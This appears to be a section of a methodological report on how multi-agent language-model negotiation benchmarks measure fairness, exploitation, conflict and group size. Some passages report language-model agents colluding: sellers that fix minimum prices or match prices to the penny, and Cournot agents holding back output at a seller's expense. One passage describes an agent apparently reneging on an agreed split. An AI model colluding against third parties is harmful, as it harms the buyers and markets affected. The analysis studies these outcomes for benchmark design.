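The last column of the table is the *Gini coefficient*, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes. It is the sum of the differences in payoff between all pairs of agents, divided by the total payoff times the number of agents. It ranges from zero, when all payoffs are equal, to a maximum of 0.5 with two agents or 0.9 with ten, so a researcher who varies the group size should divide by that maximum. Even with this correction, the coefficient is zero whether two agents get 5 each or 7.5 each, and it does not show which model earned more.

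### Sharing the cost of a joint project

In some games the agents pay for something that all of them will use, and the main question is who pays how much. A common reference here is the *Lindahl equilibrium*. *Funding Public Projects* (2020) describes it as the equilibrium of an artificial market for public goods. Each agent faces a personal price per unit, and the prices satisfy two conditions:

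each agent's price = the value of one more unit to that agent

the prices add up to the cost of one more unit

At these prices, all the agents want the same amount.

Suppose two shopkeepers want to light their street, which costs 6 per unit of lighting. When they have *q* units, extra lighting is worth 8 − *q* per unit to the first shopkeeper and 4 − *q*/2 to the second. These values add up to the cost when *q* is 4, so the personal prices are 4 for the first and 2 for the second. If they split the cost equally, at 3 each per unit, the first would want 5 units and the second only 2.

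Two shopkeepers buy four units, which are worth 24 in total to the first and 12 to the second. Under Lindahl cost sharing, the first pays 16 and the second pays 8, so their net gains are 8 and 4. If the first persuades the second to split the bill equally instead, the gains are 12 and 0, and the first shopkeeper's exploitation index is +50%.

It is +100% when measured against the Nash bargaining solution. *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy* (2015) proves that this solution gives agents equal gains when they can divide the payments however they like, and here equal gains are 6 each. Even the Lindahl outcome would put the first shopkeeper 33% above that gain.

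The two references sometimes coincide. *Funding Public Projects* cites a 2016 proof by Fain and colleagues that, when a group divides a fixed budget and values add up, maximising the product of payoffs produces a Lindahl equilibrium. *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2020) shows more generally that every Lindahl payoff is the Nash bargaining solution of some related bargaining problem.

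The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* measures exploitation against the Nash bargaining solution in item allocation and diplomatic accords, but against Lindahl cost sharing in participatory budgeting, where agents fund projects together. It finds the strongest signs of exploitation in the first two games. The games may really differ in this way, but changing the reference can also change the index a lot, as the street lighting example shows. Scoring the budgeting game against both references would help to distinguish these two explanations.

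### Equilibrium as a reference

Researchers also compare agents with an equilibrium, which describes what self-interested players would do and makes no claim about what they deserve. The standard kind, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, is called a *Nash equilibrium*. The prediction assumes that the players care only about their own payoffs and correctly expect what the others will do. (It is a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution, despite the name.)

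When players have private information, the usual reference is a *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*. Each player starts with probabilities for what it cannot see, updates them from the other players' moves, and chooses its best action at every point given the updated probabilities. To calculate the equilibrium, the researcher must specify the starting probabilities and, in bargaining, usually each player's *discount factor*, the fraction of a deal's value that remains after one round of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% (0.9 × 0.9) as much as the same deal in round one.

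*When LLM Agents Negotiate* put all of this in the prompts. A seller did not know whether its buyer faced high or low demand, but knew that each was equally likely. In equilibrium, agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. They captured 95.4% of the available surplus before discounting for delay. After discounting, they captured only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

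The choice between these two figures can decide which model looks better. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% before discounting. Discounting reduced Qwen3-Max to 50.8% but Gemini only to 79.3%, because Qwen3-Max took longer to agree. But language models exchange offers in seconds, so an extra round may make almost no difference to their owners. The paper therefore treats the discounted figure as a stress test. A benchmark that reported only that figure would penalise models for holding out for a better deal, even if the delay did no harm.

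An equilibrium can also be very unequal. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, where both sides know everything, a seller who moves first gets this share of the surplus:

(1 − buyer's factor) / (1 − buyer's factor × seller's factor)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the seller gets 53%. If the buyer's falls to 0.4, the seller gets 94%, although neither side has become more skilful. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) calls it naive to assume that models will settle into equilibrium play and so produce rational and fair outcomes. The formula shows that even equilibrium play can produce an unfair split.

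Some games have no equilibrium to compare outcomes with. In the first half of Deng and colleagues' experiments, neither agent knew anything about the other's price limit, not even probabilities, so the game had no well-defined equilibrium. The researchers used the midpoint price as the benchmark instead. Their agents traded about 92% of the time, well above the theoretical maximum of about 74% for related games with partial information. This does not show that the agents outperformed rational players, because no existing model matched their game.

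### When agents cooperate instead

The hardest case for equilibrium scores is one in which the agents depart from the prediction and do better. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two such games. One was a Cournot game, in which each player chooses a quantity and the total quantity sets the price. Each unit was worth 15 to either agent, and the price per unit equalled the total that both bought:

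payoff = own quantity × (15 − total quantity)

In the Nash equilibrium, each agent buys 5 and earns 25. If each buys only 3.75, each earns about 28.1. An agent that expects its partner to buy 3.75 can earn 31.6 in that round by buying 5.625, which leaves the partner with 21.1.

Both agents started at 5. One cut its purchase to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75. When the researchers made one agent raise its purchase to 5.625, the other retaliated by raising its own to 5, then returned to 3.75 once the first had backed down. Cooperation weakened towards the end, and in the last round, with no future cooperation to protect, the agent played its selfish best response.

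Yao and colleagues estimate from each move how much weight an agent puts on the other's payoff, from 0 for a selfish best response to 1 for maximising the total. An agent that buys 4 while its partner buys 5 scores 0.4. The estimate is useful, but the same behaviour could also come from caution rather than concern for the other's payoff.

In the second game, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still get half the resource each and earn 0.9. The prompt pointed out that lower bids would help everyone and told the agents to match low bids and punish high ones, so they cooperated partly because they were told to. When the researchers told agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, play converged to the Nash equilibrium. Judged against that equilibrium, the same model could therefore look rational or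 poor, depending on whether its instructions mentioned the future.

In larger groups, agents that saw only the total of everyone's choices did not learn to cooperate, although that total was enough to work out their own payoffs. When one of two agents valued the good much more than the other did, both went back to playing selfishly.

A benchmark would count cooperation between these agents as a mistake if it scored them by their distance from equilibrium, but as a success if it scored them by joint efficiency, since the equilibrium in the Cournot game yields only 89% of the best total. However, that total leaves out whoever sells to the agents, and the seller's revenue falls from 100 to about 56 when the agents hold back. In a real market this would be collusion, so high joint efficiency is a good result only if the score includes everyone affected.

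### Are the agents exploitable?

*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* looks for weaknesses in language models by placing them in auctions, markets and public goods games whose Nash equilibria can be calculated exactly, then comparing the results with the equilibrium predictions. It also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models systematically departed from equilibrium. They conceded too much, gave in to pressure and to anchoring (in which an opening figure pulls later offers towards it), and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

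*Exploitability* measures how much a well-chosen opponent could gain from an agent's way of playing, whereas the exploitation index measures what the agent took from a particular partner. In the Cournot game, an agent that always buys 3.75 is exploitable, because an opponent can earn 31.6 against it instead of the equilibrium 25. Yao and colleagues' agents were less exploitable because they retaliated. Playing agents against an adversary would distinguish one that cooperates until someone cheats from one that concedes to everybody, which measuring their distance from equilibrium would not. That part of the exploitability study is therefore more informative than the comparison with equilibrium alone.

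### Choosing what counts as fair

Every fairness reference involves a judgement about what people deserve. Suppose agent 1 in the three-item game can get 6 points elsewhere, while agent 2 still can't get any. The Nash bargaining solution moves from 7.5 points each to 9 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. The deal that left agent 1 20% above fair is now exactly fair, because the solution rewards an agent for having a better alternative. Someone who thinks a rich buyer should not get better terms just for being able to walk away would reject this reference. Equal payoffs ignore the alternative, but one could reasonably object that agent 1 shouldn't have to give up what it could have had anyway. Lindahl cost sharing charges people according to how much they benefit, which is also a contestable principle.

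The scores are still useful despite this objection, but the claim that "the stronger model exploits the weaker one" is incomplete until the researcher says by what standard. Researchers can address this by reporting scores against several reference points, along with each agent's payoff and outside option so that readers can apply their own. They should also name their main reference point before running the games, because otherwise they can pick whichever one gives the most striking result.

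Zhang and colleagues report joint efficiency separately from the surplus that stronger agents extract, which holds up better than any combined score would when people disagree about fairness. Some judgments about exploitation also depend less than others on the fairness standard used. When the shopkeepers' gains are 12 and 0, the first shopkeeper gets more than either the Lindahl or the Nash reference would allow. When the gains are 8 and 4, the first exceeds only the Nash reference, so calling that outcome exploitation requires choosing Nash over Lindahl.

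## Changing how much the agents' interests conflict

When both agents value items A, B and C at 6, 3 and 1 points, every point one gains is a point the other loses. If one agent wants only A and the other wants only C, both can get everything they want. To vary competition systematically between these extremes, a researcher needs a numerical measure of it. Several exist, and the same game can look more competitive under one than under another.

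### Comparing preferences or deals

The simplest number measures how similar the agents' preferences are. Cosine similarity, a common formula, multiplies the two agents' values for each item, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists. For values of 6, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 6, it gives

similarity = (6 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 6) / (√46 × √46) = 21/46 = 0.46

where 46 is the sum of the squares of 6, 3 and 1. Identical preferences score 1, and agents that want entirely different items score 0.

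How much agents' interests conflict depends on the rules of the game as well as on how similar their preferences are. Similar preferences create conflict when agents divide items, because they want the same things, but remove it when agents choose one outcome for everybody, such as the cheese on a shared pizza or the terms of a treaty. Zhang and colleagues vary competition in both item allocation and treaty bargaining, so the same similarity score would mean strong competition in the first and weak competition in the second.

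*Opposition* takes the rules into account because it is calculated from the possible deals. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) defines it as the distance from the point where both sides are completely satisfied to the closest possible deal. In the three-item game, the closest deal gives the agents 9 and 6 out of 10, which is a distance of 0.41. NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, can calculate a version of this measure for any scenario. Because opposition depends only on the closest deal, a game with hundreds of nearly equivalent deals can score the same as one with a single good deal that is hard to find.

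### Changing what the agents want

A researcher can also leave the items alone and change the agents' goals. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, did this with a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls:

player 1's reward = player 1's points + λ × player 2's points

When λ is 1, the players share one goal. When it is 0, each player cares only about its own points. When it is −1, the game is *zero-sum*, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

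Changing λ also changes the scale of the scores. In self-play, GPT-4 got 57% of the best possible average with λ at 0 and 59% with λ at 1, where the players share a goal. Its raw average rose from 4.3 to 8.8, but the maximum also doubled, from 7.5 to 15. With λ at −1, the self-play average is always zero. Failing to agree also scores zero, so any unequal deal leaves one player worse off than no deal.

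### Temptation in the prisoner's dilemma

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting whatever the other does. Four payoffs define the game: *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both defect and *S* for cooperating against a defector, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe the incentives with three indices:

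temptation = (*T* − *R*) / *T*

risk = (*P* − *S*) / *P*

efficiency = (*R* − *P*) / *R*

The older K-index, (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *S*), combines all four payoffs but can give different games the same value. *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* payoffs of 11, 10, 6 and 1 give a K-index of 0.4, and so do payoffs of 11, 7, 3 and 1, but defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point in the first game and 4 in the second. The three separate indices show this difference, but they are also flawed. Adding 10 points to every payoff in the second game lowers its temptation index from 36% to 19%, although defecting still gains 4 points.

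In three experiments with 1,993 people, Gächter and colleagues found that cooperation consistently rose with the efficiency index. Cooperation fell clearly with temptation only when participants played several games, and risk had no significant effect. Mengel's earlier review of 96 studies, *Risk and Temptation* (2018), had found that risk best explained cooperation in one-shot games. When Gächter and colleagues reanalysed those data using only games that met the standard conditions for a prisoner's dilemma, neither risk nor temptation had a significant effect.

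These results matter for sweeps because changing a single payoff often changes two incentives. Raising *R*, for example, makes cooperation more valuable and defection less tempting, so either change could explain an increase in cooperation. The indices apply only to games with two moves, but most negotiations have many possible offers.

### Splitting a game into shared and opposed interests

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) shows that any two-player game is the sum of two games, one in which the players' payoffs are identical and one in which they are exactly opposed. At each outcome, both players receive the average of their original payoffs in the first game. In the second, one player gains half the difference between the original payoffs and the other loses the same amount.

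In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120 and 40 | 240 and 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600 and 80 | 300 and 100 |

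When vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport, the shared part is 340 each, and the opposed part is +260 for vendor 1 and −260 for vendor 2. Kalai and Kalai use this split to find a fair side payment. The best outcome in the shared part is worth 340 to each vendor. The opposed part, played as a separate game, is worth 100 to vendor 1 and −100 to vendor 2. Adding these values gives fair payoffs of 440 for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2, which they can reach if vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160.

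A researcher could use the split to measure conflict by comparing how much each part varies across the four outcomes. The opposed part accounts for 51% of the variation, measured by squared deviations from the average. Comparing the sizes of the two parts would not work, because a fixed daily bonus for both vendors would enlarge the shared part without affecting any decision. Both approaches need payoffs in a common unit, such as money.

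The measure based on variation also counts outcomes that nobody would choose. Suppose one agent wants only item A and the other wants only item C. Both can get everything they want, but the opposed part still accounts for 50% of the variation, because the calculation includes divisions that give each agent the item that only the other wants.

Candogan and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, split games differently. They set aside the part of each player's payoff that its own move doesn't affect, then divide the rest into a *potential* part, in which one function tracks every player's gain from switching moves, and a *harmonic* part, in which the incentives to switch form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. They consider this more natural than splitting a game into shared and opposed interests because it isolates what affects the players' choices. *Characterizing the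 Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) turns their split into a single number, which is zero for a purely harmonic game. This number helps predict whether players who keep adjusting their moves will settle down, but it doesn't measure how much their interests conflict. The prisoner's dilemmas above would get the highest score despite the conflict in them, because they are all potential games.

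### Scarcity and the compatibility ratio

*Scarcity* is how much the agents want relative to how much there is. If there were two copies of every item in the three-item game, both agents could have everything, whatever their preferences. But scarcity doesn't measure whether the agents want the same things.

The *compatibility ratio* reflects both supply and preferences. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) defines it as *M*/*C*, where *M* is the largest total payoff the agents can achieve together and *C* is the sum of the highest payoffs each could get if the others' payoffs were ignored. In the three-item game, each agent would get 10 if it had every item, so *C* is 20. The largest total payoff is 15, so the ratio is 0.75. The table compares this game with the two extremes, assuming that items can't be divided.

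| Values for A, B and C | Similarity | Opposition | *M*/*C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 20/20 = 1 |
| 6, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 6 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| 6, 3, 1 and 6, 3, 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 10/20 = 0.5 |

The best possible total falls from 20 to 10 as conflict increases, so even perfect negotiators would earn half as much. The Princeton thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more competition lowered total payoffs in all three of its games. Lower payoffs show worse negotiation only if joint efficiency also fell.

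The ratio doesn't depend on what the agents get if they fail to agree. In the three-item game, it is 0.75 whether their outside options are worth 0 or 7 each, although at 7 no division makes both better off. Subtracting the outside options from both totals would lower it to 1/6 in the second case. In prisoner's dilemmas, the ratio also leaves out the incentive that had the most effect on people in Gächter and colleagues' experiments. Games with payoffs of 11, 7, 3 and 1 and of 11, 7, 6 and 1 both have a ratio of 14/22, but mutual cooperation gains each player 4 points over mutual defection in the first game and only 1 in the second.

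### The same ratio in a larger group

Suppose *N* agents divide some items and each values the whole set at *V*. If each had its way, their payoffs would add up to *N* × *V*, so this is *C*. The group can always achieve a total of at least *V* by giving everything to one agent, so *M* is at least *V*. The ratio therefore cannot fall below

*V* / (*N* × *V*) = 1/*N*

It reaches this floor when all the agents have identical preferences, because every full division then totals *V*. The floor is 0.5 for two agents but 0.1 for ten, so a ratio of 0.5 means total conflict in a pair and much less in a group of ten. A researcher who added agents while holding *M*/*C* at 0.5 would be easing the conflict at the same time. To correct for this, the ratio can be rescaled so that 0 is the floor and 1 means that everyone can have everything they want:

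rescaled ratio = (*N* × *M*/*C* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

| Agents | *M*/*C* | Rescaled ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The formula assumes that the agents' individual maximums are equal. If one agent values the items at 6, 3 and 1 and the other values them at 18, 9 and 3, they want the same things in the same proportions. But *M* is 30 and *C* is 40, so the ratio is 0.75, the same as in a game where a good trade is available.

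Even the rescaled ratio is a group average, so it can suggest little conflict when two agents are in total conflict with each other. For example, the ratio is 0.89 if two of ten agents want exactly the same items and the other eight each want something different.

### Competitive payoffs and competitive wording

A researcher can also make agents compete by telling them to, but this tests the effect of instructions rather than payoffs. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), GPT models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs but different instructions. They cooperated 34% of the time with competitive prompts, 56% with control prompts and 67% with altruistic ones. If a researcher made the payoffs more opposed and also described the other agent as a rival, the wording could account for much of the change in behavior.

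The names of the moves can suggest an answer, so *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a choice between investing in "project green" and "project blue". If both players choose green, each gets 5 points. If only one chooses blue, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. The researchers also quizzed the models on the rules before play to avoid mistaking confusion for selfishness.

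The cleanest way to study both influences is to run every level of payoff conflict with neutral wording and with competitive wording. Changing λ makes this harder because the researcher has to describe the new goal to the agents. The researcher can change the compatibility ratio by changing only the numbers and keeping the instructions the same.

### A sweep over the compatibility ratio

Yao, Zou and Hawkins took this approach in a game where two agents buy from a common supply, such as 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold. Each agent has a budget of 18 and three private projects. One project might need three units of stone and earn 9 points each time the agent completes it. The agents send up to five messages each, then submit their purchases separately. If they ask for more of any resource than the supply contains, called an *overdraw*, both get nothing. They play four rounds.

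A program generated the scenarios by starting with six random projects and repeatedly changing their requirements and rewards until the compatibility ratio was within 0.05 of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.0. It also required that

- both agents could earn the same maximum alone
- the best joint plan could favour either agent equally
- there was more than one best joint plan
- each agent could afford all of its projects.

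Supplies and budgets were the same at every ratio, so the conflict came from what the projects needed. The researchers then kept only scenarios that every model in the study could solve alone, on its first attempt, with all the information.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash in all six pairings, including each model with itself. At each ratio, they also varied whether the partner stayed the same and whether the projects changed between rounds. They ran ten games for each combination, for a total of 720 games and 2,880 rounds. They played each configuration twice, swapping which agent spoke first, and varied the resource names.

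Agents overdrew in 24.7% of rounds at a ratio of 0.5, compared with 6.9% at 1.0. The table shows joint efficiency at each ratio. Its last two columns show how often each pair overdrew and how often it found the best joint plan at 0.5. All figures are percentages.

| Pair | Efficiency at 0.5 | Efficiency at 0.8 | Efficiency at 1.0 | Overdraw at 0.5 | Best plan at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 68.2 | 85.6 | 94.0 | 22.7 | 38.4 |
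| Sonnet with itself | 63.7 | 79.4 | 91.1 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen with itself | 56.8 | 61.2 | 76.1 | 38.8 | 32.5 |
| Sonnet and GPT-5 mini | 79.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 10.6 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen | 74.0 | 77.4 | 87.4 | 16.9 | 31.9 |
| Qwen and Sonnet | 63.8 | 74.1 | 85.1 | 29.4 | 21.9 |

Every pair did worse as conflict increased, but the differences between models did not grow steadily. In self-play, GPT-5 mini led Qwen by 18 points at a ratio of 1.0, by 24 at 0.8 and by 11 at 0.5. Comparing only two of these levels could suggest that conflict either widens or narrows the gap, depending on which two.

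To see how much the conversation helped, the researchers had each model play a copy of itself without messages. Messages raised average efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% at a ratio of 0.5, from 29.0% to 75.3% at 0.8 and from 56.8% to 87.2% at 1.0. At a ratio of 1.0 the agents' goals are compatible, but the agents may still find it hard to coordinate without talking, because each can reach its maximum in several ways and some of these use up resources the other needs.

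Mixed pairs did better than same-model pairs under strong conflict. At 0.5, two of the three mixed pairs clearly beat both members' self-play scores, while Qwen and Sonnet only matched Sonnet's. The researchers suggest that differences in behaviour may help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. Mixed pairs did better almost entirely because they avoided overdraws. In rounds without an overdraw, all six pairs achieved about 88% to 93% efficiency, calculated by dividing each pair's efficiency by its share of valid rounds. Mixed pairs also found the best joint plan less often than two GPT-5 mini agents did.

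### What solving the scenarios alone can prove

The filter rules out one explanation for the low scores at 0.5, that the high-conflict scenarios were too hard for the models to work out, because every model had solved every remaining scenario at least once. But one success does not show that a model is reliable, since a model that solves a scenario 60% of the time would also pass the test 60% of the time. The filter also removed any scenario that only the stronger models could solve, which probably made the models look more alike than they are. Only 15 scenarios remained, four of them at the highest level of conflict, so quirks of those four could affect the results.

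Testing whether an agent can work out a plan alone also does not show whether it can keep to that plan after a conversation. In one game, an agent proposed taking 8 units of wood and leaving 2 for its partner, and the partner accepted. The agent then noticed that 10 units would let it complete its project twice, for 18 points instead of 9, and asked for all 10. The two requests totalled 12 units, but only 10 existed, so both agents got nothing. Yao, Zou and Hawkins interpret this as forgetting the agreement, because the agent's private reasoning did not mention its own proposal. They acknowledge that distinguishing such failures from deliberate defection needs more work.

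The researchers also ran 120 further games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen received full descriptions of each other's projects. Average efficiency rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the share of rounds in which the pair found the best joint plan fell from 52.9% to 50.0%. Missing information therefore explains some of the lost efficiency, but not why the pair missed the best plan so often.

An agent may also understand the best joint plan but reject it. In one of the scenarios at 0.5, either agent could earn 27 points alone, and the best joint total was 29, which required one agent to take 27 and the other to accept 2. The benchmark counts a split of 18 and 9 as a failure to find the best plan because it totals only 27, although its Nash product (the two scores multiplied together) is 162, compared with 54 for the split of 27 and 2. Each agent was prompted to maximise its own reward, so the one offered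 2 points had a good reason to refuse.

Agents with a lasting partner could solve this by taking turns, which would give each an average of 14.5 points per round, but they rarely did. In games where the projects stayed the same, the higher earner changed between consecutive rounds only 16.3% of the time, and the agents alternated through all four rounds in just 2.2% of games. The filter cannot show whether the agents failed to think of taking turns or did not trust each other to do it. The prompt may have encouraged distrust, because its example of a private thought included the words "I should bluff". This example appeared at every ratio, including when the agents' goals were fully compatible.

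## Changing the number of agents

Every game in that sweep had two agents. A researcher can't find out how a group of ten would do just by adding eight agents to the same game, because the extra agents also change the game. If ten agents divided items A, B and C, for example, at least seven would get nothing, however well they negotiated.

### What else changes

The table shows how a game with 20 items and ten rounds of messages changes when only the number of agents varies, assuming each agent sends one message per round and sees the whole conversation.

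| | 2 agents | 4 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per agent | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Possible coalitions | 1 | 11 | 1,013 |
| Messages sent | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Messages read | 180 | 720 | 4,500 |

A *coalition* is any group of two or more agents that act together, and *N* agents can form 2^*N* − *N* − 1 of them. Two agents can only agree or fail to agree, but if a majority of ten agents can pass a deal, any six can split everything and leave the other four with nothing.

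The amount of reading grows with the square of the group size. A language model processes the conversation again each time it replies, so over *T* rounds

messages read = *N*² × *T* × (*T* − 1) / 2

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses this count to work out how much computation debates between agents require. Going from 2 to 10 agents multiplies the reading 25-fold, because five times as many agents each read five times as much. Models that handle long texts well therefore gain a bigger advantage in larger groups. If agents see only what the others wrote in the previous round, the total falls from 4,500 to 810 for ten agents and from 180 to 18 for two. The larger group then reads 45 times as much as the smaller one, up from 25 times.

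Limiting the total number of turns keeps the conversation short but gives each agent fewer turns as more agents are added. The six parties in Abdelnabi and colleagues' game share 24 turns, so each gets four. If ten parties shared the same 24 turns, each would get two or three.

When the number of agents changes, researchers can keep items, turns, computing budgets and payoffs constant either for the whole group or for each agent, but not both. Larger groups also find it harder to reach unanimous consent, and their lowest possible compatibility ratio falls to 1/*N*.

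### The public-goods game

Economists met this problem long before language models, in a game they use to study free-riding. Each player has some money and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by *r* and divides it equally among all *N* players, whether or not they contributed. For each unit that a player contributes, the group gets back *r* and the player gets back

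private return = *r* / *N*

If *r* is above 1 and the private return is below 1, the group does best when everyone contributes everything, but each player does best by contributing nothing.

With four players and an *r* of 1.6, the private return is 0.4. A researcher can raise the number of players to ten in two ways.

| Version | Players | Private return | Group return (*r*) | Contributors needed to come out ahead |
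|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3 |
| Same group return | 10 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Same private return | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

The last column shows the smallest number of players who would each gain by contributing together if everyone else contributed nothing. At a private return of 0.16, six contributors each get back 0.96 for every unit they put in, while seven each get back 1.12.

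If contributions fell in the version with the same group return, it could be because contributors now lose 0.84 on each unit instead of 0.6. If they rose in the version with the same private return, it could be because each unit now returns 2.5 times as much to the group. Both returns can't stay the same when the number of players changes, because the group return is *N* times the private return. The researcher should therefore run both versions. If contributions fall in both, the number of players is a likely cause. If they fall only when the private return falls, the weaker incentive is a better explanation.

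Raw payoffs would be misleading here because full cooperation earns each player 1.6 per unit in one version and 4 in the other. The proportion of money contributed is a better measure, and in this game it equals the proportion of the available surplus that the group gains.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, made this comparison with groups of 4 and 10 people. Larger groups contributed less when the private return fell as the group grew. When the private return stayed the same, they found no evidence that the number of players mattered by itself. If anything, the groups of 10 contributed slightly more.

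Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, extended the design to groups of 40 and 100, with 1,908 participants in 87 new experiments. These groups provided the public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10, although many economists expected free-riding to get worse in large groups. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, the larger groups did better at a private return of 0.3, but size had no significant effect at 0.75. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, compared groups of four and eight and also found that the larger groups contributed more when the private return was low. An experiment with only one private return could therefore have reported either a benefit of size or no effect, depending on the return.

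The 1994 study is also a good model for designing a sweep. Paying a hundred people at once was too expensive, so Isaac and colleagues rewarded students with course credit and spread the ten rounds over days or weeks. Earlier experiments had paid cash and finished in an hour or two. The researchers also ran groups of 4 and 10 under the new procedure, because comparing their large groups with the older small ones would have confounded group size with payment and pace. They chose private returns that let them vary group size while holding either the group return or the private return fixed. Groups of 4 with a private return of 0.3 have the same group return, 1.2, as groups of 40 with a private return of 0.03, and other groups of 40 kept the private return at 0.3. They based the credit on where each student's earnings fell between the lowest and highest possible, so nobody could earn more credit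 just by being in a larger group.

### More sellers in a market

Experiments on competition between firms suggest the opposite. In *Two are Few and Four are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001) had people run firms in Cournot markets. Firms in two-firm markets sometimes colluded by holding back production to keep the price up. Markets with three firms tended to produce the Nash equilibrium quantity. Markets with four or five firms never colluded, and some produced nearly as much as a fully competitive market would. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 periods, pairs of firms learned to collude, but none of the four-firm markets became permanently collusive.

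Adding firms also changes the incentives, however. Suppose *N* agents play the Cournot game in which two copies of Gemini Pro learned to cooperate. If all of them hold back to maximise their joint payoff, one that cheats multiplies its own payoff for that round by

(*N* + 1)² / (4*N*)

Cheating therefore raises an agent's payoff by 12.5% in a pair and by 56% in a group of four, and it triples the payoff in a group of ten. The Nash equilibrium also yields a smaller share of the best joint payoff as the group grows: 89% with two agents, 64% with four and 33% with ten. Ten agents playing the equilibrium exactly would look far less cooperative than two agents doing so, so a sweep over group size should compare each group with the equilibrium for its own size.

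Language-model sellers may not follow the human pattern. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs each set a price to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

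The comparison with people is imperfect because the human firms chose quantities instead of prices, and several of the results reviewed in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* apply only when the firms can't communicate. Anthropic also doesn't break its results down by number of sellers. Still, its results suggest that having four sellers isn't enough to rule out collusion when the sellers are language models.

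### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, vary group size in a setting closer to real use. In their main environment, 4, 8 or 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. Paliskara and colleagues compare three arrangements:

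- a coordinator, which is a single agent serving every researcher
- a silent team, with one agent per researcher and no messages between agents
- a communicating team, with one agent per researcher and messages.

The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the maximum the budget allows. Agents don't see these values and must infer them from what the researchers write about deadlines and consequences. The table gives the averages over all scenarios.

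| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Communicating team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Replacing the coordinator with a team also changes what each agent knows and is told to do. Each team member starts with only its own researcher's request and is not instructed to maximise the total, which the score measures. Some of the gap may come from agents doing what their users asked.

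Messages helped a great deal in this environment but not in a second one, where patients' agents booked urgent appointments at a full clinic. There, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. The agents could already share information through the patient notes, so they had less need for messages.

In the token-budget environment, a smaller share of the agents ever acted when teams were larger. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four but only 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the shares were 82% and 25%. The number of active agents fell from about 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 but rose slightly for GPT-5.6-sol, from about 3.3 to 4.0. Inaction harms the team's results in this environment because jobs start automatically and use up the budget unless an agent cancels the less important ones.

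The main weakness of this comparison is that each team size had different scenarios: ten for four users, eight for eight users and seven for sixteen users. Larger teams scored lower, but their scenarios may also have been harder. Dividing each score by the best possible outcome adjusts for how much value was available but not for how hard it was to find.

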